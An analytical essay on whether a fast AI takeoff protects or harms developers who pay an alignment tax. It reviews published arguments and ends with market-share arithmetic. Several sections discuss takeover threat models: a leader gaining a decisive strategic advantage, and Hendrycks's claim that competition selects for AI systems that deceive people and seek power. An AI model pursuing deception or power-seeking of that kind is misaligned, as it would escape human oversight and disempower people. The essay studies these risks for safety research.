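# Does a Fast AI Takeoff Leave Competition Time to Punish Safe Developers?

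## What competitive selection is, and what counts as a fast takeoff

Companies that develop advanced AI compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, but they don't all spend the same amount on making their systems safe. To see how competition might affect a company that does more safety work, suppose two companies are otherwise equal, with the same money, chips and skill. Both train a system and test it briefly. The first then releases its system, while the second spends another three months looking for dangerous behavior and training it away.

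If AI improves gradually over twenty years, the second company releases late again and again, and it may lose customers until it closes or gives up the extra three months. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within half a year, there isn't time for repeated late releases. The company may survive because the transition ends before many customers have left, or it may have no chance because its rival is alone in the lead for half of the transition. The outcome depends on how fast competition eliminates a practice that puts a company at a disadvantage, compared with how fast AI improves.

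Competitive selection is the process by which practices that cost more than they return lose share. A safe developer, as the term is used here, is one that bears a safety cost its rivals do not. The term refers only to that cost, so a safe developer's systems may still be dangerous.

### Why an alignment method has to be affordable

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. An alignment method that works well in the laboratory protects nobody if developers can't use it without falling too far behind their competitors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safe use of AI systems that make predictions, therefore requires an approach to reducing AI risk to be both safe and competitive. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the extreme example of a proposal to do nothing. A developer that builds nothing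 causes no catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the risk from other developers, who carry on as before.

The argument is that using an alignment method makes a system more expensive, less capable or later to release, and among many developers at least one will skip it. Customers and investors prefer that developer's system, so over time the careful developers shrink or start skipping the method too. Most of the AI in use then comes from developers that skipped the method, so it has not solved the problem, however good it is.

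This can fail at several points. A rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of avoiding the alignment tax, so *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, limits its warning to markets where nobody enforces a common standard. The advantage may also be too small to matter. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, thinks it plausible that a developer gains little by cutting ethical corners, in which case only extremely intense competition would be a worry. Finally, selection works "over time". Kokotajlo observes that gradually outcompeting the more scrupulous systems "takes time", and a short enough transition might end first.

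### The alignment tax

The extra money, delay or lost performance involved in building a system safely rather than unsafely is usually called the alignment tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing it. *Alignment tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. The entry describes the likely tax as somewhere in between and gives Christiano's two responses, which are finding developers willing to accept the tax or doing research to reduce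 it.

Kokotajlo distinguishes three respects in which a system can keep up with its rivals or fall behind them, and Leike's post has a tax to match each one, with examples from OpenAI's own products:

- Cost competitiveness is how a system compares in the price of building and running it. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 itself had cost.
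- Performance competitiveness is how it compares in ability at the tasks that matter. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety restrictions, which made it worse for some legitimate uses.
- Date competitiveness is how soon it can exist. Alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike wrote.

Hubinger uses only two categories, performance competitiveness and training competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead, so it combines money and time. That is harmless for most purposes, but takeoff speed requires separating them, because a well-funded developer can pay 10 percent more for years, while no amount of money can reliably make up a three-month delay once a rival has gotten there first.

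Lost performance, however, can be converted into money. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computation a company needs when running the aligned model to match the unaligned model's performance. A company that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one pays for twice the computation, a tax of 100 percent. He suspects that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market in the long run, particularly for models accessed through an API, because customers can easily switch suppliers.

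All of these taxes can change. The delay fell from nine months to three through the reuse of data and code, but Leike warns against assuming it will keep falling. He expects that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, especially once they do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the infrastructure for those techniques was still being developed when he wrote. So the delay could grow again just when AI is improving fastest.

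The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to answers from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, although Leike notes that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add to the tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the possibility that negative taxes are more widespread. Where the tax is negative, competition spreads the safety practice, and the speed of takeoff hardly matters to the developer's survival. The remaining dispute is over safety work that customers do not pay for, such as long evaluations, refusals, and holding back a finished model for another quarter.

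### How competition removes a costly practice

"The market will punish them" covers at least three different mechanisms, and they need very different amounts of time.

The most direct mechanism of competitive selection is that safe developers go out of business. A company that earns less than it spends can keep operating on savings and new investment, so it closes only after a run of bad results and, usually, a failed attempt to raise money. If closure were the only mechanism, nearly every developer would survive a transition of a few months.

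Customers and capital can also move between companies without any company going out of business. Leike writes that customers who care about a particular ability go to the supplier whose model does it better. His example is DALL·E 2, whose rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. He calls this a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. Customers can start switching after a single release, but it takes repeated releases to turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in market share. Investors can move faster because they act on the profits they expect and don't have to wait for financial results.

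Customers can only leave a product that is on sale, and this limit matters more the faster AI improves. If a developer uses its best systems only inside the company, for instance for alignment research, it can't lose customers over how those systems perform. Leike argues that such research can tolerate enormous performance taxes. If the computing for automated alignment research would cost 1 percent as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 percent raises that to only 11 percent. Delay is still harmful in his account, because alignment has to keep up with what the systems can do. In a very fast takeoff, much of the decisive work might happen inside companies, which would weaken the pressure from customers and leave developers competing on how soon they finish.

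Finally, a company can survive, keep its customers and drop the practice. Sometimes it does so after losing business, in which case this mechanism is as slow as the losses that trigger it. But managers who read a competitor's announcements may expect to fall behind and cut the extra three months before any customer leaves. This is anticipation, and it requires only a belief about what rivals will do, not repeated rounds of competition. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes how a company may well wish after a public failure that it had paid for more testing, but beforehand is more conscious of the danger that a faster rival will get there first and of the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

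Competitive selection is slow when it works through bankruptcies and market share, which is why a short transition might protect safe developers. But managers may also cut safety spending because they expect to lose to competitors, and those expectations can change in an afternoon. If most of the pressure on safety spending comes from such expectations, a short transition may not protect safe developers, and may even make their managers more afraid of losing.

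To attribute an abandoned safety practice to competitive selection, however, one has to show that the developer would have kept it without rivals. Leike points out that even a developer with no competitors would have reasons to avoid a heavy tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue.

### Measuring the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if this period is short, but writers disagree a good deal about how short it must be.

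In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes him, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use two categories, a fast takeoff that can last months and a slow one that can last a few years. A six-month transition is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by theirs.

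The length of a takeoff affects how much competition can happen during it. In three days, customers don't have time to renegotiate contracts and investors don't have time to close funding rounds, so selection could act only through anticipation, before the takeoff began. In a three-year takeoff, companies can release several generations of models and raise money more than once.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano instead measured the effect on the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts records a companion version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The longer doubling has to be complete first because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles, so without that condition every takeoff would count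 as slow. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent, while an economy growing at 3 percent takes over twenty years to double. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is therefore fast if the world economy skips the intermediate stage of very rapid growth.

His "slow" takeoff is quick by ordinary standards. His definition guarantees about four years of extraordinary growth before the explosive phase, and a takeoff of that length would most naturally count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. Two people can therefore agree that "a slow takeoff gives competition time to work" when one means four years and the other means fifty.

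Another drawback of the economic test is that world output may lag behind what AI can do, because businesses need time to adopt it. One developer could pull decisively ahead of the others before the statistics show it. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses a measure closer to ability. It is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. But this measure describes AI in general and does not capture the gap between the first developer and the second.

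### How long it lasts and when it begins

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post about an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, reproduces a passage that combines the two in a two-by-two matrix. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, could come soon or late, and the takeoff from there could be slow or fast. According to the passage, many at OpenAI considered an early start with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because a late start would let more computing power accumulate for the first AGI to use at once. The essay itself, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, holds that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. The reason given in the quoted passage is that it leaves more time to solve the technical problem and to adapt. Whether it also gives competition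 more time to remove the developers working on that problem is a separate consideration.

The date a takeoff starts matters to safe developers because companies compete before it begins. Suppose a takeoff lasts three weeks but starts in fifteen years. By then, safe developers will have had fifteen years to lose customers, shut down or drop their costlier practices, and the takeoff's speed can protect only those that remain. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, recommends for related reasons that people describe the shape of progress before takeoff separately from the speed of the takeoff. It quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who expects that any fast takeoff would probably occur in a world already far into a slow one. If he is right, a fast takeoff would follow a long period of commercial competition, and its speed could not undo the effects that competition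 had already had on safety spending.

The two sides disagree about how a fast takeoff affects safe developers. One side holds that competition is slow to remove practices that put developers at a disadvantage, so a fast enough takeoff will end before competition has eliminated the safe developers. The other holds that a fast takeoff turns even a small delay into a decisive disadvantage, so a safe developer loses sooner, and with less chance of catching up, than in a slow one.

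## The arguments that a fast takeoff protects safe developers, and that it harms them

How long a takeoff lasts affects what developers compete on, and therefore which of them win. Kokotajlo illustrated this in 2020 with three scenarios. He doesn't claim they are the most likely ones, but both sides of the dispute can cite them.

### Three scenarios, three kinds of competition

In the scenario Kokotajlo calls FOOM, one company's AI becomes capable enough that it starts improving, and getting cheaper, extremely fast. Whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all others permanently. Control over the future is then mostly a date competition, which the earliest developer wins. In Kokotajlo's example, a project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price loses because the system takes 100 days longer to build.

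In Gradual Economic Takeover, the world economy speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, but no person, company or AI holds most of the power. The values of the most popular AI designs shape the future, and designs become popular by being good and cheap. In that competition, 100 days hardly matter, so the project that lost in FOOM would probably win here.

Final Conflict has the same economic background, but several factions spend almost a decade competing for control of the world, mostly through propaganda, alliances and "cold" warfare. The cleverest faction wins, even against a richer one. Each faction therefore needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, even if they are expensive, so this is mostly a performance competition.

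A safety method can work in one of these scenarios and fail in another. Kokotajlo thinks value learning, in which developers train state-of-the-art systems to have human values, is slow to get right but cheap and capable once it works, so it suits the gradual scenario. He expects iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train AIs to imitate people and then scale them up while trying to keep them aligned, to be ready fairly early but to be weaker and more expensive. In FOOM, the weakness wouldn't matter as long as the system reached the threshold, and the expense would matter little because the first project to get close could attract huge investment, for instance through nationalization.

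Kokotajlo's remark that outcompeting scrupulous systems takes time was part of his answer to a worry about very competitive AI economies. The worry is that competitors will gradually strip out everything people value for its own sake, such as art and leisure, because it costs something. With more time, more designs appear, and small differences in cost and performance start to matter more than luck. But aligning a system also takes time, so a contest that depends too heavily on which system is ready first looks grim too. He suggests that perhaps we should hope for something in between, "a moderate date competition".

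Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how long such a contest would last, and there may be no suitable length, because competition could eliminate the developers working on alignment before they finish. If alignment takes five years and competition eliminates those developers in three, a four-year takeoff would be long enough to drive them out but would still end before the research was done.

### The case for protection

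The argument that a fast takeoff protects safe developers has four premises:

1. Safe developers bear a cost that their rivals avoid.
2. They can go on bearing it while they have profits, savings or patient investors.
3. Competition uses up these reserves gradually, as more companies enter the market and managers pay closer attention to costs.
4. A fast takeoff ends before competition has used them up.

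If this argument is right, more safe developers will still be in business and paying for safety at the end of a fast takeoff than at the end of a slow one.

JP Addison (2021) made a version of this argument in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had long expected a fast takeoff that left one actor with most of the power, but had become at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and "multipolar", with power spread among many. He had hoped that in a fast takeoff, concerned companies would use the best available alignment methods once they got close to AGI, but he expected a slow one to give them growing economic reasons to ignore safety. If safe systems cost 10 percent more, he wrote, a few leading labs that were "not yet ruthlessly optimized" could probably be persuaded to pay. Getting a trillion-dollar company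 to give up 10 percent of its budget would take a lot of public pressure, since its bosses had reached their positions by protecting their budgets.

A commenter named Mauricio pointed out that Addison hadn't explained why small companies would be more willing to pay for safety than large ones. He suggested that shareholders who see how valuable AI is becoming might appoint executives who care only about profit, or that intense competition might select for such executives. But he also gave reasons to expect the opposite. A slow takeoff might make shareholders so rich that they cared less about additional profit. It would also leave time for small and medium-sized accidents to frighten customers and regulators into acting. And economies of scale might give one developer a big lead well before AGI, which would weaken competition. Addison replied that this all seemed reasonable.

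I don't think the argument holds up in its original form after this exchange. Addison assumes the 10 percent figure, and his argument depends on the leading companies still being small when takeoff begins. But Alphabet, which owned Google and the AI lab DeepMind, was already worth more than a trillion dollars when he wrote.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offers a better economic reason in *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023): "An oligopoly can pay an alignment tax; a competitive equilibrium cannot." An oligopoly is a market with only a few large sellers. Suppose a service costs $70 to provide and safety adds $7, which is the alignment tax. If a few sellers can keep the price at $100, a safe developer can pay the tax out of its profit and still make $23 on each sale. If many sellers have driven the price down to $70, it loses $7 on each sale and can't raise its price without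 losing its customers.

Millidge expects a slow takeoff to produce many specialized AI systems competing to fill every economic niche. He thinks this would improve humanity's chances in the short run but leave them almost hopeless in the long run. He is unsure whether AI will spread out this way. When he wrote, large general-purpose models were becoming concentrated among a few companies, but cheaper chips and the growing use of AI agents favored wider distribution.

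His argument favors having few developers, which isn't the same as having a fast takeoff. Even if takeoff is slow, the market could remain an oligopoly for twenty years if only enormous companies can afford to train the best models. An oligopolist also doesn't have to spend its profits on safety, and those profits are little help if it fears finishing three months behind a rival.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* starts from the same fact but makes the case for an early start and a slow takeoff, the combination OpenAI prefers. Its two writers reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning without fully accepting it. They argue that the leading labs can still coordinate because there are only a handful, all Western, and most acknowledge the risks. There may be more labs later, as companies catch up or employees leave to found new ones. The writers concede that a slow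 takeoff probably involves more developers, but think an early start would partly make up for that. So someone who wants few competitors has as much reason to want takeoff to start soon as to want it to finish quickly.

### Does long competition wear away good values?

A more ambitious version of the case for protection concerns the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet its three conditions: they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. He imagines a company that tells its AI never to break the law and a less responsible rival that tells its AI only not to get caught. The rival's system has more options and will generally do better, so others copy it. Over many repetitions, this process favors systems that deceive people and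 seek power, even if some developers have built safe ones.

Hendrycks assumes that many AI systems will spread and improve progressively, which he finds more reasonable than a single AI taking over almost overnight. If a single AI did take over that way, there would be no competing systems to select among, which seems to support the idea that a fast takeoff escapes selection. But Hendrycks also argues that selection depends on the number of generations, not calendar time, and that several AI generations could fit into minutes. If each generation took ten minutes, a three-week takeoff would contain about 3,000 of them.

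This is a serious but not fatal problem for the protection argument, which assumes that AI can speed up while competition doesn't. Three thousand generations inside one company's data center don't take customers from a safe developer, and if that company chooses which versions to keep, it can select for safety. Competition between companies would speed up too only if AI systems did much of the buying, investing and managing. Hendrycks expects companies to give AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, but whether that happens before or during a fast takeoff is an open question.

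Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves in ways their makers didn't fully understand. He presents this change as competition eroding safety. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the gain was enormous and the change took about two decades, so the example is little help in estimating how quickly a developer would lose by spending three more months on testing.

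*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow process that could end badly even if every developer solved its own alignment problem. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people, who also have less power to make them do so. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind companies that hand decisions to AI. According to the paper's summary, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

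Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on how long "eventually" is, so we can't conclude from it that a takeoff of, say, two years would be short enough to prevent this. They also describe how people and companies stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to make those skills obsolete, which makes replacement more likely before AI can do the work. If they are right, some of the damage comes before takeoff, and a short takeoff can't avoid it.

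*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. If the upheaval slowed AI development, people might have a chance to regain that influence, and a gradual takeoff would be less dangerous than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

Millidge has also changed his emphasis since his 2023 essay, which predicted that competition among AI systems would destroy whatever alignment they started with. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), he argued that human values came from harsh competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favored kindness, friendship and anger at cheats. Competing AI systems might develop something similar.

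He says this requires competitors to have roughly equal power, be able to gain from trade, and meet often enough for reputation to matter. A fast takeoff that leaves one developer far ahead removes the equality and most of the repeated dealings, so this version of the argument favors a slow takeoff. But I doubt it offers people much security. AI systems might cooperate very well with each other and still have little reason to include people, who would by then be much less powerful than they are.

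### The case for harm

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Safety work delays a developer's system.
2. During a fast takeoff, AI improves so quickly that a short lead becomes a huge difference in ability.
3. A huge difference in ability gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Between two otherwise equal developers, the one that skips the safety work gets there first.

The conclusion is that a safe developer loses permanently because of a delay that it could have survived in a slow takeoff.

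The effect of a three-month lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. In a ten-year takeoff, the follower competes with the leader for nearly the whole period and is never more than three months behind. In a two-week takeoff, the leader finishes about eleven weeks before the follower starts.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known treatment of such leads in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. According to a blog's summary of the chapter, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a lead of months in reaching strong superintelligence could be enough for the first project to stop every competitor and form a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. Bostrom expects progress to accelerate after a "crossover" point, when AI is contributing much of the work of improving itself, which would raise the leader's chances of doing this even if the takeoff wasn't fast. *Superintelligence 6*, a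 reading-group post that summarizes his case for this acceleration, calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book and disagrees with it.

Katja Grace (2014) introduced the chapter on leads to the same reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. She noted that before the crossover, most of the improvement in a project's AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

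One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to lose to it. Another commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project wouldn't need to out-produce everyone, since an advantage in a small, well-chosen area such as military power might be enough.

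Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in ability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out the general form of this reply, which is that sudden jumps are rare and coalitions will form against a leader.

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that whether AI is a race depends on takeoff speed. He was responding to people who oppose slowing AI down because China might "win". Thomas Edison got rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, he argues, but neither invention gave its home country lasting dominance, and every developed country now has both. A country two years behind in AI would normally have somewhat worse AI, just as the rivals of the first country with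 stealth bombers had slightly worse planes. The exception is a fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind could find overnight that its opponent has fusion power and starships.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed with this history and argued that these had all been races, and that the American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s or 1970s, through two world wars. Others answered that the United States had a larger industrial economy and more oil anyway, so it is hard to say how much being first contributed. I think Alexander is right that catching up was possible, but a sixty-year lead is long enough to ruin a competitor.

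Alexander argues that if AI jumps overnight from slightly above human level to godlike ability, nobody has a chance to find and fix its faults on the way. Because he doesn't count winning the race with an unaligned system as a victory, he doesn't conclude that developers facing a fast takeoff should hurry. He would prefer everyone to cooperate in using an alignment method once somebody has found one, and his second choice is for the careful developers to win. The lack of time to fix faults also weakens the argument that a fast takeoff protects safe developers. A safe developer might survive until a very fast takeoff begins and still fail, because it would need to have already finished the work it had planned to do on more advanced systems.

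When Alexander wrote the essay, he was skeptical of fast takeoffs because AI development seemed limited by computing power. In *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025), he later took seriously a transition of about a year driven by better software alone. By his earlier reasoning, he should now worry more about leads of a few months.

Another weakness of the harm argument is that it assumes the two developers start out level. A fast takeoff favors whoever is ahead, and that could be the safe developer. With a one-year lead, it can spend three months on testing and still finish nine months early. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies on this in *The free world must prevail*, where he writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. The commenter who disputed Alexander's history made the same point about nuclear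 power, arguing that a big lead allowed the United States to develop safety procedures and encourage other countries to adopt them.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases Alexander's estimate, from a later essay about competition with China, that safety regulations add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Such a small cost would hardly affect who finishes first, but an inexpensive test may still take months.

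### Why a low alignment tax helps at either speed

In the discussion that Addison started, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (posting as steve2152) argued that the alignment tax should be as low as possible whether takeoff is fast or slow, but for different reasons in each case.

In a fast takeoff with one winner, some developers will accept the delay that safety work causes and others won't, and the aim is for one that accepts it to win. Suppose a safe developer would finish a 20-month project four months before its nearest rival if it did no safety work. If safety work adds 10 percent to the project's length, the developer takes two months longer and still wins. If it adds 25 percent, the developer loses by a month.

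In a slow takeoff with many developers, nearly all of them have to accept the safety tax, meaning the extra resources and time needed to make AI safe. Even if one careful developer wins, the others continue to build and sell AI. Byrnes thinks they might accept a tax of 1 percent, since companies have their own reasons to want safe systems, including legal risk, reputation and employees who care about their children. He is much less hopeful that they would all agree to use a hundred times as much computing power and add three years of tests before release.

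He gives the fast case a slight advantage for methods with a high tax. Such a method would almost certainly be useless in a slow, multipolar takeoff and "probably useless" in a fast one, where there is at least a small chance that the safe developers are far enough ahead to absorb the tax and still win. This is a modest form of the protection argument. It depends on the safe developers' lead and does not require competition to be slow.

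Byrnes also warns against assuming that a slow takeoff leaves enough time. Even after someone solves alignment, it might take years or decades for every relevant developer to agree to use the solution. He considers a hundred-year takeoff slow enough, but a ten-year one slow enough only if somebody immediately finds a simple solution that requires developers to give up almost nothing.

I find Byrnes's advice hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which speed is better for safe developers. They can survive at either speed if the tax is close to zero, and probably at neither if it is several years of delay. The disagreement is about the taxes in between, such as a three-month delay or a 10 percent higher cost.

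### The facts in dispute

For taxes of that size, the two sides disagree about the following matters of fact:

- How long competition takes to eliminate a safety practice. The protection argument requires this to take longer than the takeoff, and it fails if managers drop the practice in anticipation.
- Whether competition speeds up along with AI. It might if AI systems do the buying and investing, but not if people still have to negotiate contracts and approve funding.
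- How long the leaders' leads are compared with the delays that safety work causes. A three-month delay is harmless to a developer that is a year ahead and may be fatal to one that is level with its rival.
- Whether a short lead grows during takeoff or rivals close it by copying, stealing or forming coalitions.
- How many developers there are when takeoff begins, and whether they still have profits to spend on safety.
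- Whether developers can do the important safety work before takeoff. If they can only do it on the most advanced systems, a very fast takeoff leaves a safe developer no time to use its methods, even if it has survived.
- Whether a slow takeoff produces accidents that lead customers and governments to demand safety. If it does, longer competition could reward safe developers, and both arguments would be wrong about what happens to them in a slow takeoff.

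## The arithmetic of market share under a safety cost

Whether a faster takeoff helps or harms a safe developer depends on what form its safety cost takes. A cost of "10 percent" could mean growing a tenth more slowly than a rival, or losing ten percentage points of growth every year. The cost could also be a delay, such as three months. A model with two developers is enough to show how much the results differ.

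### From growth rates to market share

Let S be the size of the safe developer and U the size of its rival, in revenue, users or computing power. If S grows at rate a and U at rate b, then

dS/dt = aS and dU/dt = bU.

The safe developer's share of the total is x = S/(S + U). The quotient rule gives the rate at which that share changes:

dx/dt = (U·dS/dt − S·dU/dt)/(S + U)² = SU(a − b)/(S + U)² = x(1 − x)(a − b).

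This is the replicator equation for two types, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing types change. The safe developer's share falls whenever its rival grows faster. It falls fastest near one half, where x(1 − x) is largest, and slowly when it is close to zero.

The odds, meaning the safe share divided by the unsafe share, are easier to work with. They equal x/(1 − x), which is just S/U, and since S and U both grow exponentially,

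odds at time t = starting odds × e^((a − b)t).

Equal shares correspond to odds of 1, and a share of one third corresponds to odds of ½. In general, the share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the growth rates change over time, including by accelerating, the exponent becomes the difference between the two rates added up over the whole period.

Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, uses the same quantity to measure natural selection. This selection coefficient, the rate at which the logarithm of the odds changes, equals the difference in growth rates if neither type affects the other's growth. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* applies the formula to two competing lines of cancer cells under the same condition. AI developers affect each other's growth by taking each other's customers and staff, so a and b must measure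 growth after those gains and losses.

The three cases below are illustrations with invented costs. In each of them the two developers start with equal shares.

### Case 1: a cost proportional to growth

Suppose the safe developer grows 10 percent more slowly than its rival, however fast the rival grows. This might happen if the safe developer reserves a tenth of its researchers and chips for safety work and its growth depends on the rest.

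When the rival has grown by a factor G, the safe developer has grown by G^0.9, so the ratio of its share to the rival's is G^0.9/G, or G^−0.1. The safe developer's share is 44 percent once the rival has grown tenfold, 33 percent after a thousandfold and 20 percent after a millionfold. For it to fall to 1 percent, the rival would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰.

The formula does not include calendar time. Thousandfold growth leaves the safe developer with a third of the market whether it takes thirty years or three weeks, so a faster takeoff with the same total growth selects just as strongly against safe developers. If a fast takeoff also produces more total growth, the selection against them is stronger.

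Bacteria in a laboratory behave in much this way. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, measure a strain's fitness by growing it in a flask with a competitor and dividing its growth rate by the competitor's, which is the same as dividing the number of times each has doubled. In their long-running experiment, researchers dilute each population a hundredfold every day, and it regrows through about 6.6 doublings. A strain with a fitness of 0.9 would grow 63-fold while its competitor grew a hundredfold, and would fall from half of the bacteria to 39 percent. The result would be the same if a colder room slowed both strains equally and the regrowth took a week.

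A developer can also thrive while losing market share. The one that ends up with a third of the market has still grown 500-fold, so it has no reason to go bankrupt. It is at risk only if its rival can use being twice as large to shut it out of the market.

Selection can also stop when growth stops. In one of Chevin's simulations, one type grows by 9 percent per generation and the other by 8 percent, and both face the same limit of 100,000 individuals. The selection coefficient shrinks toward zero as they approach that limit. A shared limit on electricity or chips could similarly protect a slower developer, although companies can still take customers from each other in a market that has stopped growing.

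### Case 2: a cost that follows the calendar

Contracts, hiring and fundraising may not speed up just because AI does. Suppose they leave the safe developer's growth rate 0.1 a year below its rival's. If the two start with equal shares, the ratio of the safe developer's share to its rival's after t years is e^(−0.1t). The safe developer then has 47.5 percent of the market after one year and 27 percent after ten.

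This is the only one of the three cases in which speed protects the safe developer, and it requires a strong assumption. If the rival grows a thousandfold in ten years, its growth rate is 0.69 a year, and a disadvantage of 0.1 is about 14 percent of that. If the same growth takes one year, the rate is 6.9 and the disadvantage is only 1.4 percent of it. So the safe developer's handicap, relative to growth, must fall to a tenth when takeoff is ten times faster. That is believable for contracts and hiring but much less so for computing power, because a developer that reserves a tenth of its chips for safety gives up a tenth of its computing power however fast takeoff is.

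Chevin found that biologists often blur this distinction. Of nine articles he reviewed, six reported only the ratio of two growth rates, which isn't enough to calculate how quickly one type would replace the other. People who talk about a 10 percent alignment tax omit the same information. A growth rate 10 percent below a rival's is 0.1 a year lower only if the rival grows about 2.7-fold a year.

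### Case 3: a fixed delay

Now suppose the safe developer stands still for three months while it tests its system, and then grows exactly as fast as its rival. If market share is proportional to capability, the odds depend on how many times capability doubles in three months:

odds = 2^(−3/D), where D is the doubling time in months.

In this case, faster capability growth lowers the safe developer's market share. The share is 46 percent if capability doubles yearly, 37 percent if it doubles every four months and 11 percent if it doubles monthly.

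The four-month figure is closest to recent experience. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts the doubling time for the length of task AI can reliably complete at roughly four months, down from seven. With a seven-month doubling time, the safe developer would have kept 43 percent.

The weakest step in this calculation is the one from capability to market share, because task length isn't a measure of revenue. If revenue rises with the square of capability, the safe developer's share falls from 37 percent to 26 percent. If it rises only with the square root, because customers don't need the best system for most of their work, the share is 44 percent.

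If doubling times stay constant, the safe developer also loses market share only during its three-month delay. After that, its share falls further if doubling times shorten and recovers if they lengthen. The same is true if it tests every model for three months but starts building the next one on time, since it stays three months behind. If each test also postpones the next model, the delays add up. With one such test a year, the developer grows for nine months out of every twelve. This is Case 1 with a handicap of 25 percent, and thousandfold growth leaves the developer with 15 percent of the market.

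### Why the best length may lie in the middle

A real developer would probably bear several of these costs at once. Each cost multiplies the odds by some factor, so the factors can simply be multiplied together. Suppose the rival grows a thousandfold during takeoff, and the safe developer has both the calendar disadvantage of Case 2 and the three-month delay of Case 3. If takeoff lasts T years, the odds are

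e^(−0.1T) × 1000^(−0.25/T),

provided that takeoff lasts at least as long as the delay. The safe developer's share at the end is then:

| Length of takeoff | Calendar cost alone | Delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 49% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 year | 48% | 15% | 14% |
| 4 years | 40% | 39% | 30% |
| 10 years | 27% | 46% | 24% |
| 20 years | 12% | 48% | 11% |

With these numbers, the safe developer does best in a takeoff of about four years. A six-month takeoff is far worse for it than a twenty-year one. Adding the 10 percent handicap of Case 1 would halve the odds in every row without changing which length is best.

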